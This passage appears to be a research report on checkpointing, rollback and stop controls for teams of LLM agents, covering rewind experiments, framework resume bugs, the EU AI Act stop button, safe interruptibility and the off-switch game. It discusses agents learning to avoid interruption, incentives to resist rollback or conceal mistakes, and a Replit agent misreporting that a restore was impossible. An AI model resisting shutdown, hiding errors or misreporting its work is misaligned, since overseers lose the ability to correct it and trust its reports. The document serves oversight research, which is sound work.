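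Comparing targeted edits with arbitrary ones can also help show whether a diagnosis is useful. Luan and colleagues applied one edit to each of 536 failures by teams of agents. Edits aimed at a suspicious step repaired 20.15% of the failures, while edits at a random step repaired 3.7% and three complete reruns without guidance repaired 6.9%. A diagnosis sometimes adds less. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a single model's chains of reasoning and found that retrying with a diagnosis recovered 18.5% of failures, compared with 15.1% for retrying without one.

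Both sets of reruns have to start from the same restored state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that the reruns can still differ from the original run. They restored snapshots at 24 points in a task whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the random number generator's position. When that was restored too, all 24 matched. The test had no language model in it, and the final result was the same every time, so the practical effect on agents is unknown.

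The same gap matters less for testing whether an edit helps, since edited and unedited reruns share it, than for establishing what caused the original failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim about that cause needs evidence from reruns. They also warn against correcting an agent's history while leaving the damage in its files, because that combination might never have occurred in a real run.

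If the overseer controls the randomness, using the same random draws in both branches reduces the noise. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does this with pairs of runs from one snapshot. Commercial model services may not allow control over the random draws.

In the running example, one selective rollback repeats 6 agent-hours of work, so ten edited and ten unedited reruns of the team would take 120 agent-hours, three times as much as the whole run up to 8:00. The overseer can reduce this by stopping each rerun as soon as the suspected fault would show. C finished its table at 6:30, half an hour after its checkpoint, so twenty reruns of C alone would take about 10 agent-hours. The harness must block outside actions in these reruns, or the partner might receive twenty more emails.

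An overseer who can check the result directly may not need the comparison. If a rerun of C produces a table that the overseer can verify, it doesn't matter whether the edit or luck was responsible. The overseer needs the unedited reruns when they can't verify the result, or when they want to reuse the correction with other agents or in future runs.

### Who should redirect the agent

A person may know things that appear nowhere in the log, such as what the partner wanted or which unit the industry uses. But a person has little time to read, and even someone who reads the log well may not find the fault. In Shen and colleagues' study, a human engineer wrongly reported a mistake in only one of ten successful runs. But when the researchers tested ten of the steps the engineer had marked in failed runs, they found that the agent's chance of success had not fallen at five of them.

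An automated reviewer can read every message and act during the run. In Luan and colleagues' system, fixed rules and a model check each step as it finishes. When a step looks suspicious enough, the system pauses the team, rebuilds the history up to that step and continues with a repair instruction. This method repaired 20.15% of failures.

False alarms are the main danger. In Shen and colleagues' study, two of the four reviewer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Restarting the task from scratch whenever one of the four reviewers marked a mistake would have lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it would have discarded runs that were going well.

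Reviewers in ReplayRCA's live test were more restrained. They examined each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would fail. They intervened in between 1 and 8 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed, and did almost no harm to those runs. However, a model that explains failures well may be worse at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed finished failures and +30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. During live supervision, it often intervened early by making the agent read another document, and the agent could still make its original mistake afterward. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

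The orchestrator is best placed to act quickly, but it usually receives only the subagents' reports. In the running example, C's misleading note was already in the orchestrator's context by 7:10. An orchestrator may also have caused the fault itself, as when it told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. It can sensibly retry a subagent that reports an error. But when a subagent's plausible result turns out to be wrong, someone outside the affected set should choose the checkpoint and write the correction, with access to the subagent's full history and the orchestrator's instructions.

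## Whether going back works better than carrying on or starting again

Once the overseer knows that C used a wrong conversion, C can carry on from 8:00 and repair its table, start again from 0:00 with a warning about the mistake, or go back to 6:00 with the same warning. Carrying on keeps all of C's work, including whatever depends on the mistake. Starting again removes the mistake but also discards six hours of sound work. Going back discards two hours of work. Several experiments in 2026 compared these choices, but all of the experiments used agents working alone.

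### The same tasks under three strategies

The system in *AgentRewind* saves the conversation and project files together before every model call. The agent has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each. The other returns the agent to a chosen point and requires a note about the abandoned attempt. The harness adds this note, and those from any earlier rewinds, to the restored conversation.

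The researchers tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered list of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks it against the list and reports only the first unmet requirement. The requirements affect one another. In one task, the agent must recover colleagues' lost work from a code repository and purge leaked passwords from the same repository. If it purges the passwords first, the lost work can never be recovered.

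A run ends when the agent succeeds or when five submissions in a row fail at the same requirement. Runs have no limit on time, steps or tokens, so the strategies can use different amounts of compute.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* allows a similar comparison on three benchmarks, which cover household tasks, simulated science experiments and web research respectively. In that paper, agents that started again had at most two attempts. The table gives success rates from both papers, and its last three rows show averages over the three benchmarks.

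| Tasks | Model | Carry on | Restart with lessons | Roll back with a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| MettleBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |
| Three benchmarks | Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| Three benchmarks | DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 69.4% |
| Three benchmarks | Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

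Rolling back came first in all six rows. Restarting beat carrying on in four rows and lost in two. But each paper tested its own rollback system, which probably received more care than the alternatives, and some of the leads are small. Rolling back solved about four more of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 than carrying on did. Rolling back's lead over restarting was not statistically significant with GPT-5.4 mini on MettleBench.

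MettleBench may also favour going back more than ordinary work would. Its tasks often involve operations that the tools can't reverse, such as rewriting a repository's history, and every failed submission gets an accurate report. Rewinding had a modest advantage over the best alternative on tasks with short runs and a much larger one on tasks with medium and long runs.

A separate test compared rewinding with carrying on from the same starting state. The researchers took 50 runs that had carried on until the five-failure rule stopped them, and made two copies of each final state. Both copies received a message that pointed out the repeated failure and asked for a different approach, but only one could rewind. Rewinding rescued 30% of the runs, compared with 8% for carrying on. The test put carrying on at a disadvantage, because it had already failed five times in each run. An overseer who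 catches a mistake early might find it much easier to repair.

### Why repairs fail

One MettleBench task shows how the strategies can produce different results. *AgentRewind* describes the task as run with GPT-5.4 mini. The agent had to fix a software library that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a folder of images. It had to leave six of the files unchanged because they were deliberately malformed to test that the library rejects bad input.

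The agent that carried on repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six malformed files with valid ones. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals. The run ended with 9 of 10 requirements met.

Each restart restored the original files and discarded the library repairs. Over 26 restarts the agent failed in different ways, sometimes damaging the files again and sometimes leaving out a document. It finished with 8 of 10.

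The agent that could rewind made the same mistake with the setting. It then went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, keeping the repairs and recovering the original files. With a note of what the setting had done, it met all ten requirements on the next attempt. Going back worked much better here because the agent had done a lot of good work before the mistake, and the mistake destroyed something it couldn't recreate. If C's only error is a column of wrong numbers that it can recompute from intact data, carrying on may do just as well.

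Even a successful repair can take a long time. Wu and colleagues estimate that a one-second rollback tool would have shortened one run by 29%. In that run, Claude Opus 4.6 was starting an operating system in an emulator and spent about three minutes dealing with a program that would not stop and kept a network port occupied. In a second run, the agent wrote four scripts to sort 17 documents, and the first three were wrong. Moving the files back after each failure used 36% of the tokens the run added, but skipping this step would have saved only 3% of the time. These estimates are best cases because they assume that the agent would have called the rollback at the right moment and picked the right checkpoint.

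### A partial rollback can be worse than none

*AgentRewind* also removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Restores files and conversation, adds a note | 87.8% |
| Leaves the conversation as it was | 65.9% |
| Carries on without any rollback | 62.2% |
| Adds no note | 51.2% |
| Leaves the files as they were | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. Leaving the files as they were creates the same mismatch that spoils crash recovery, and without a note the agent tends to repeat its mistake.

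Restoring the files but not the conversation was barely better than carrying on. The old conversation describes files that no longer exist, and its mistakes may encourage new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when the context contains their own earlier errors, and that showing them only the most recent turns helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier errors stop having this effect when a model reasons at length before each answer, so they may matter less for newer models, though the outdated descriptions would remain a problem.

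### When and where to go back

An agent that can rewind doesn't necessarily use the ability well. In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a rewind function to several agents built on a small model with 4 billion parameters. For most of them, the success rate rose or fell by only a point or two. After training that rewarded useful rewinds, success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 76.6% without rewinding to 87.5% with it. GPT-5.4 needed no such training on MettleBench, perhaps because it is far more capable, or because the harness prompted it to consider a rewind after each failed check.

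In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the acting agent can only ask for a rollback and give a reason. The separate reviewer that decides uses the same underlying model with different instructions, and these rule out a rollback in several situations:

- An action keeps having no effect because a precondition is missing. The agent should meet the precondition and carry on.
- The agent believes something that the system's stored knowledge already contradicts. That knowledge survives a rollback, so going back adds nothing.
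- The agent is still finding out new things, even if it has not yet made progress on the goal.

The software also refuses automatically if the agent has done nothing since its last rollback.

The second rule doesn't apply to C, because restoring its 6:00 conversation removes the wrong conversion unless long-term memory or a note brings it back.

When the reviewer lets an agent continue, it also rates the urgency of the next review, *ρ*, from 0 to 1. The next review comes after

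*L* = *L*min + (1 − *ρ*)(*L*max − *L*min)

steps, where the default limits are 4 and 8. An urgency of 0.5 therefore means a review in six steps.

Once the reviewer approves a rollback, the system picks the checkpoint in two stages. A model first identifies a narrow range of steps where the trouble probably began. It then compares short descriptions of the saved states in that range and picks the latest one without the obstacle.

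The choice of checkpoint made a clear difference with the strongest of the three models, Qwen3.8-27B, on the 271 science tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Carry on without notes | 70.1% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 71.6% |
| Choose a checkpoint in one stage, with notes | 72.0% |
| Roll back without giving the agent notes | 74.2% |
| Keep notes but never roll back | 75.6% |
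| Full system | 79.7% |

Going back to a badly chosen point worked less well than continuing from the current point and taking notes. With the weakest model, Qwen3-14B, all the versions with notes or rollback scored within three points of each other, so a reviewer has to be fairly capable before the added complexity is worthwhile. More rollbacks did not help either. The full system averaged fewer than 1.3 rollbacks per science task. An older method averaged about three, and for two of the three models its average score across all the benchmarks was lower than that of carrying on.

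### A note can bring the mistake back

The agent that made the mistake often writes the note, so the note can bring back a false belief that the rollback had just removed.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* describes an agent that had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in a simulated house. The agent could hold only one object and picked up a hand towel first, so the simulator returned "Nothing happens" for every later attempt to pick something up. The reviewer blamed the sink and the objects, and the stored memory ended up listing the cloth as something the agent couldn't take.

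The fourth rollback returned the agent to the start with an empty hand, so it could now take the cloth. But the memory still contained advice against taking the cloth, and the agent picked up the towel again. It failed after nine rollbacks. Six of them returned to the same checkpoint, partly because the model choosing the checkpoint misread the count of earlier returns and chose the one with the higher count.

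The system's instructions forbid notes like this one. They don't allow claims that something is impossible in general, and they require each recorded cause of failure to name the conditions at the time, because a bare statement that something doesn't work rules it out everywhere. But the false claim about the cloth was stored in a separate part of the memory for lasting facts about the environment, which later accounts of failure don't replace.

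Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, found the same problem in agents that restart with lessons. In 16 household tasks where GPT-3.5-turbo kept writing nearly the same note, none of its 121 notes mentioned the right object, although the agent received the correct task again at every restart. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. When the researchers erased the notes before each attempt, the agent immediately solved two tasks that had previously taken it seven and eight attempts. It still failed the other 14, so bad notes were far from the only difficulty.

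Newer models than GPT-3.5-turbo can also keep false notes. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent thirty hours on a simulated island. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes. One agent recorded as fact that it couldn't place a rock, and later discovered that it could. In later tests, deleting a false belief from the notes improved performance, and deleting a useful technique made the agents worse at the task that needed it. An overseer should therefore be able to correct or withdraw a single note without erasing the rest.

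### Who should write the note

The faulty agent has seen the most of what happened, but it may explain its failure with the same assumption that caused it. *AgentForesight* (2026) uses this argument to support a separate auditor, since the agent's original reasoning was already what its model found most plausible. Models are also better at noticing failure than at explaining it. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B records of past attempts. Both correctly judged whether an attempt needed improvement about 94% of the time, but fewer than 30% of their analyses also identified the right steps and cause. Only fully correct analyses were strongly associated with avoiding a similar failure later.

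A separate reviewer is some protection, but in the case of the cloth the reviewer was the source of the mistake. Another option is to have ordinary software assemble the note from recorded facts. Dixit and colleagues did this by listing the actions that had no effect and those the agent kept repeating. The share of notes that mentioned the right object rose from none to 86%, though the agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. On MettleBench, the lessons in the restart strategy also came from software, which copied out the checker's reports. They were enough to raise success from 62.2% to 78.0%. (Restarting and rewinding therefore differed in who wrote the note as well as in where the agent resumed, and the experiment can't separate the two.)

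An agent may not be able to work out what to change from facts alone, and too many facts can hinder it. When Ye and colleagues gave agents up to three attempts at Minesweeper, those with short notes on the abandoned attempt won 95.3% of games, compared with 69.7% for those with the full record. Minesweeper suits notes unusually well because a failed attempt can reveal where the mines are. A compromise is to require evidence for each lesson, which the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends to limit self-reinforcing beliefs.

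For C, the overseer can supply the cause directly. Suppose the supplier's weights were in pounds and C had read them as kilograms. Left to write its own note, C might record that the supplier's file is unreliable and then avoid a good source. The overseer could write a better note that gives the unit, cites the line in the file that states it, and adds that the rest of the file is sound. C's account is still useful to the overseer as evidence, but it doesn't have to go into C's restored context.

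### Applying the results to a team

In these experiments, the agent or an automated reviewer usually had a clear signal that something was wrong, because either a program rejected the work or the simulator reported that an action had no effect. *AgentRewind* acknowledges that its method depends on such outside checks to recognise a stalled run. C's table drew no objection for an hour and a half, and an agent that considers its work finished has no reason to ask for a rollback.

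The tasks also kept nearly all their effects inside a sandbox or a game, and no other agent was using the results. In the running example, selective rollback of the affected team takes 6 agent-hours. If C could correct its table in 15 minutes, and B, the orchestrator and D could each adjust their work in another 15 minutes, repair would take one agent-hour. But the old figures would remain in all four agents' contexts, where they might cause further mistakes, and none of these studies measured how often that happens in a team.

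The overseer can try both options by forking C. The first copy carries on from 8:00 with the correction, the second starts from 6:00 with the same note, and the overseer blocks outside actions for both. If the first copy repairs the table correctly, the overseer can keep that table and stop the second copy. If the table is still wrong after half an hour, the second copy has already reached the point where C first sent its table to B.

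## How rollback differs from being able to stop an agent

When the overseer notices the mistake at 8:00, C may still be producing wrong figures, and B may be about to email more of them. A checkpoint doesn't stop either agent, so somebody has to halt them. Halting agents, letting them continue and rolling them back to a checkpoint are separate abilities that need different software.

### Five powers over a run

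| Power | What it needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A harness that holds back the next model call and can freeze running programs | Everything in place, though outside deadlines still pass and access keys still expire |
| Stop | A way to end model calls, programs and jobs started elsewhere | Half-finished work and no way back |
| Resume unchanged | Saved state, and a record of finished actions and used approvals | The original mistake |
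| Resume with changes | The same, plus a way to edit an instruction or decision | Earlier faulty work, and the text that led to it |
| Return to an earlier state | A checkpoint from before the fault, and a protected record of later actions | Effects outside the recovery boundary |

An overseer who only suspects a fault can pause the run and inspect it. But if the harness has not saved the run's state, a machine failure during the pause means the run cannot be resumed.

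El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues write in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that installing a kill switch is no technical challenge. That is true of the agent loop, since a language-model agent does nothing once its harness stops calling the model, but it is less true of whatever the agent has started. If an agent has rented a server or scheduled a nightly job, the server or job keeps running after the agent's loop ends. The harness therefore needs a list of what each agent has started and the authority to cancel it.

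Resuming a run unchanged can also be unreliable. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, had to handle network failures, usage limits and crashes in runs of 12 to 24 hours. The Claude SDK's built-in resume function did not work reliably during the tests. For their own agent, the researchers saved the whole conversation after every turn, reloaded it after an interruption and added a prompt telling the agent to continue.

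In the running example, letting C carry on from 8:00 with a correction is a resume with changes, and sending it back to 6:00 is a return to an earlier state.

### What frameworks do when a run resumes

Many agent frameworks can pause a run to ask a person for approval, then continue when the answer arrives. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, wrote a contract for this, with six properties that a framework should guarantee:

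- The run continues from the last recorded state.
- Each outside effect happens at most once per branch, even after a crash.
- If the overseer forks a run by answering the same question differently, each branch follows its own answer.
- The framework refuses to save invalid state.
- One approval counts only once.
- Two recoveries from identical records make the same decision about what to rerun.

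Khan tested five frameworks, mostly with simple programs instead of language models so the results would be repeatable. A ledger outside each framework counted the effects.

| Framework | Main results |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ignored a changed answer at the same checkpoint; saved invalid state without an error; repeated completed work after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Followed both answers on separate branches; one way of waiting repeats part of a step, as its documentation warns |
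| CrewAI | Repeated completed work after a restore, although its documentation says it doesn't |
| pydantic-graph | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Rejected damaged state with an error; restoring the same state twice repeated no effects |

The LangGraph result matters most for steering. The test program stopped to ask for a decision. Khan answered "true", then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "false", but the program continued as if the answer were "true". LangGraph stored the new answer but never used it. The same thing happened in all 80 runs with live Claude models. So an overseer who goes back to change an approval to a refusal could see the approved action happen again.

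According to Khan, the fault follows from a sensible design choice. Reusing the recorded answer lets a program safely resend an answer, for instance after a lost connection. But a repeated "yes" might also be a deliberate request for a second branch. Khan proves that no framework can always handle both cases correctly unless the request carries a mark that distinguishes them.

Several processes can also deliver the same approval at once. LangGraph ignored a repeated approval that arrived after the run had finished. But when 16 processes delivered the same approval simultaneously, the approved action ran 16 times, in all ten repetitions on each of two databases. A duplicate approval can trigger the action again for about as long as the approved step takes to run, such as about 30 seconds for a step that waits that long for a model. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared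 database before the step begins. One process succeeds, and the rest receive an error.

CrewAI's saved state did not show that a completed step had run twice, because the framework rebuilt that state from the starting values and ended with the correct count. If the step had charged a customer's card, only a record outside the framework would have shown the second charge.

These tests show that the failures exist in particular software versions, but don't measure how often they occur in practice. In the three frameworks that can wait for a person, the pending question survived when Khan killed the process, and the run later continued correctly. DBOS, a system built for workflows that must survive crashes, passed every test Khan gave it, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer.

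### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require that people be able to stop an AI system, but only if the law classes it as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to intervene while the system is running, or to interrupt it with a stop button or some comparable mechanism that leaves it halted "in a safe state".

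The requirement does not apply yet. An amendment to the AI Act postponed it from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. It would probably cover a team of agents that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that proves theorems.

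Halting an agent immediately can conflict with halting it safely. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 applicants' files between two databases by deleting each file from the old one and then adding it to the new one. Halting it between those two steps loses a file. The harness could let the agent finish the current file, but that is risky if the agent's behavior is the reason for halting it. With a checkpoint, the harness can halt the agent at once and then restore both databases to a consistent state, provided the checkpoint covers them.

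Article 14 doesn't mention checkpoints. Article 14(4)(d) requires that people can "disregard, override or reverse the output", which an overseer can sometimes do by hand. A checkpoint adds a known state to return to and a copy for investigators to examine. It can't replace the stop button, because a restored agent will start working again unless something prevents it. Restoring a checkpoint also isn't always safe, because the saved state may already contain the fault.

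### Agents that learn from being interrupted

Unlike the ways of stopping an agent discussed so far, which rely on software around it, interruptibility is a property of the agent itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes it as the requirement that an agent not learn from being interrupted to avoid future interruptions. He treats it as one part of corrigibility, in which an advanced agent lets its creators correct the mistakes they made in building it.

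The standard analysis is Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which studies reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. In its opening example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the operator still wants the boxes carried in.

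The proposed remedy treats the interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour rather than part of its task. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be its estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After the agent receives a reward *r* and reaches situation *s*′, two common methods move the estimate towards different targets:

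Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the best available action *a*′

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the action *a*′ that actually comes next

The factor *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning is "off-policy", which means it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the agent does something else. The target therefore does not fall if the operator forces a poor action in *s*′. Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns the value of what the agent actually does, including forced actions, so it assigns lower values to situations in which the operator often intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

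In their example, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one place or 1 per step by moving to another, with *γ* = 0.5. Without interruptions, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If the operator interrupts the agent in the second place at least half the time and forces an action that earns nothing, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task therefore stays where it is, and the operator never gets to interrupt it.

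The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps exploring every situation. An interruption signal must therefore have some chance of failing during learning, which would be awkward for a real stop button, although that chance can shrink toward zero over time. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method has an easy repair. They list policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, among the doubtful cases. Developers usually use methods from this family when they train language models with rewards.

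### Several learning agents

A team of agents may not be safely interruptible even if each agent is. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. Both cars learn from rewards for speed and penalties for driving too close. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which makes Adam afraid to brake even though his brake still works.

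The paper proves that agents avoid this bias if each one observes all the others' actions and learns the value of their combined actions. The learning rule must also ignore the interruptions themselves, as Q-learning does. Agents that observe only their own actions become biased even with Q-learning. Suppose two agents earn a reward when they choose the same number, and an operator often forces one of them to choose 1. The other learns that choosing 0 rarely earns the reward, but can't tell that the operator is the reason.

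El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every agent when the operator has interrupted any of them, and by excluding those steps from every agent's learning. Their proofs cover agents that store a separate value for each situation and action, but not agents that use neural networks.

### The off-switch game

An agent that learns nothing from interruptions might still reason that it should prevent one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a person, who can allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit that person but is uncertain how good the plan is.

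Suppose the plan has a 75% chance of being worth 4 to the person and a 25% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good and blocks it only when it is bad, proposing it has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 = 3. The robot therefore does best by proposing the plan and not disabling its off switch.

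If the person decides wrongly with probability *p*, proposing the plan is worth 3 − 5*p*, so it beats acting at once only while *p* is below 40%. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 4, any chance of a wrong refusal makes acting at once better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's incentive to accept an off switch comes from its uncertainty about what the person wants and from the person's competence. They make an exception for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

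These theorems about idealised agents show how an incentive to resist could arise, but a language model may not calculate expected values this way.

### Why neither property implies the other

The harness that runs an agent handles checkpointing, whereas interruptibility depends on what the agent learns or has reason to do. An agent could accept every interruption and still lose all its work because nobody saved it. A harness could also save a perfect checkpoint every minute, but if the agent had learned to hide its mistakes, the overseer would never see a reason to use one.

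Orseau and Armstrong describe a scheduled interruption, such as a nightly shutdown, for which the agent should prepare its work without trying to avoid the shutdown. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution. A harness that saves the state itself can help, because the agent then has less to prepare and less need to take the interruption into account.

### Incentives about being rolled back

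An agent that is certain its work is good has the same reason to prevent an error-prone overseer from undoing that work as from using an off switch. But a rollback lets the agent try again, while a stop ends its chance of completing the task. An agent that cares only about finishing the task should therefore resist a rollback less, unless the correction would change the task itself.

Rollback also weakens the reason to ask first. In the game above, suppose the robot acts immediately and the person later undoes bad results, but a share *q* of the harm remains because nobody notices it or can reverse it. Acting first is worth 3 − 2*q*. With perfect rollback, *q* is 0, and acting first is worth as much as asking, or more if asking causes a delay. This goes beyond the published game, but it suggests that an agent should have to ask before actions that a rollback can't undo.

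A language model's weights don't change during a run, so rolling C back can't by itself teach C to avoid rollbacks, but a model might learn to avoid them if a developer later trains it on the logs. Leaving the abandoned branches out of the logs can bias that training. Suppose a quick method works 60% of the time and scores 10 when it does, while a careful method works 80% of the time and scores 8. Failures score 0. The careful method has the higher average, 6.4 against 6, but if the failures are rolled back and left out, the quick method appears better, 10 against 8.

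| Method | Average over all attempts | Average if failures are rolled back and left out |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 6.0 | 10 |
| Careful | 6.4 | 8 |

The careful method is better, but the remaining logs make the quick one look better. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues can remove them safely only because, in their model, the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the action turns out. Rollbacks usually don't meet this condition, because overseers tend to order them when something has turned out badly.

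Keeping the abandoned branches and giving them a low score avoids that bias but can create another. If the penalty is for being rolled back, an unnoticed mistake goes unpenalised, so training may favour concealment. A better rule would grade each branch on its own results, whether or not anybody rolled it back. A weak grader would still miss hidden mistakes, but the rollback would add no penalty of its own. This argument rests on theory, not on measurements in language models.

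### Why the agent should not control its checkpoints

An agent can interfere with its checkpoints without intending to. It might delete them while clearing disk space, or save so often that new checkpoints replace the last one from before a mistake. The harness can let an agent request a save or a rollback, but it should keep the checkpoints and the log where the agent can't change them.

The agent's account of its checkpoints can also be wrong. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) quotes an email about a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent had told a user that a restore was impossible when it was not. Replit's fix was to make the agent search the company's documentation before answering. An overseer would do better with a list of checkpoints directly from the harness.

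### Whether cheap rollback changes what overseers do

Cheap rollback could make overseers readier to intervene, because a false alarm wastes less work. Let *K* be the loss from interrupting a sound run, and *H* the extra loss from leaving a faulty one alone. If the chance of a fault is *p*, intervening is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, which means when

*p* > *K*/(*K* + *H*).

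Suppose *H* is 20 agent-hours. If intervening means restarting the team in the running example, *K* is 40, and the overseer should intervene only when a fault is at least 67% likely. If it means a selective rollback, *K* is 6 and the threshold falls to 23%. Pausing to inspect the run may lower the threshold much further.

The same saving could make an overseer allow riskier runs. Suppose a shortcut would save 4 agent-hours but might cause a fault. If a fault would waste 40 agent-hours, the shortcut saves time on average only when the chance of a fault is below 10%. If rollback reduces that loss to 6 agent-hours, the limit rises to 67%. An overseer who then accepts a 67% chance of a fault instead of 10% will see nearly seven times as many faults, and nearly seven times as much of any outside harm that comes with them.

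Both calculations assume an overseer who weighs the risks correctly. The available evidence on whether people do this is indirect. In research described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take back control. An overseer who trusts rollback might similarly pay less attention to a run, though trusting that someone can undo mistakes is different from trusting a car to avoid them.

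Easy rollback also meets only some of the requirements for intervention. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a guide to overseeing agents from the research institute Data & Society, lists four: knowing what a system can and can't do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour and intervening in time. Checkpoints give the overseer more control and some material to observe, but they don't shorten the time it takes to detect a problem.

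An operator deciding whether to interrupt a run should consider how little work a rollback would lose. But the decision to start the run, or to give an agent access to email and payments, should depend on the harm that would remain after a rollback. Treating the two decisions differently lets the operator keep the benefit of rollback while limiting the risk.
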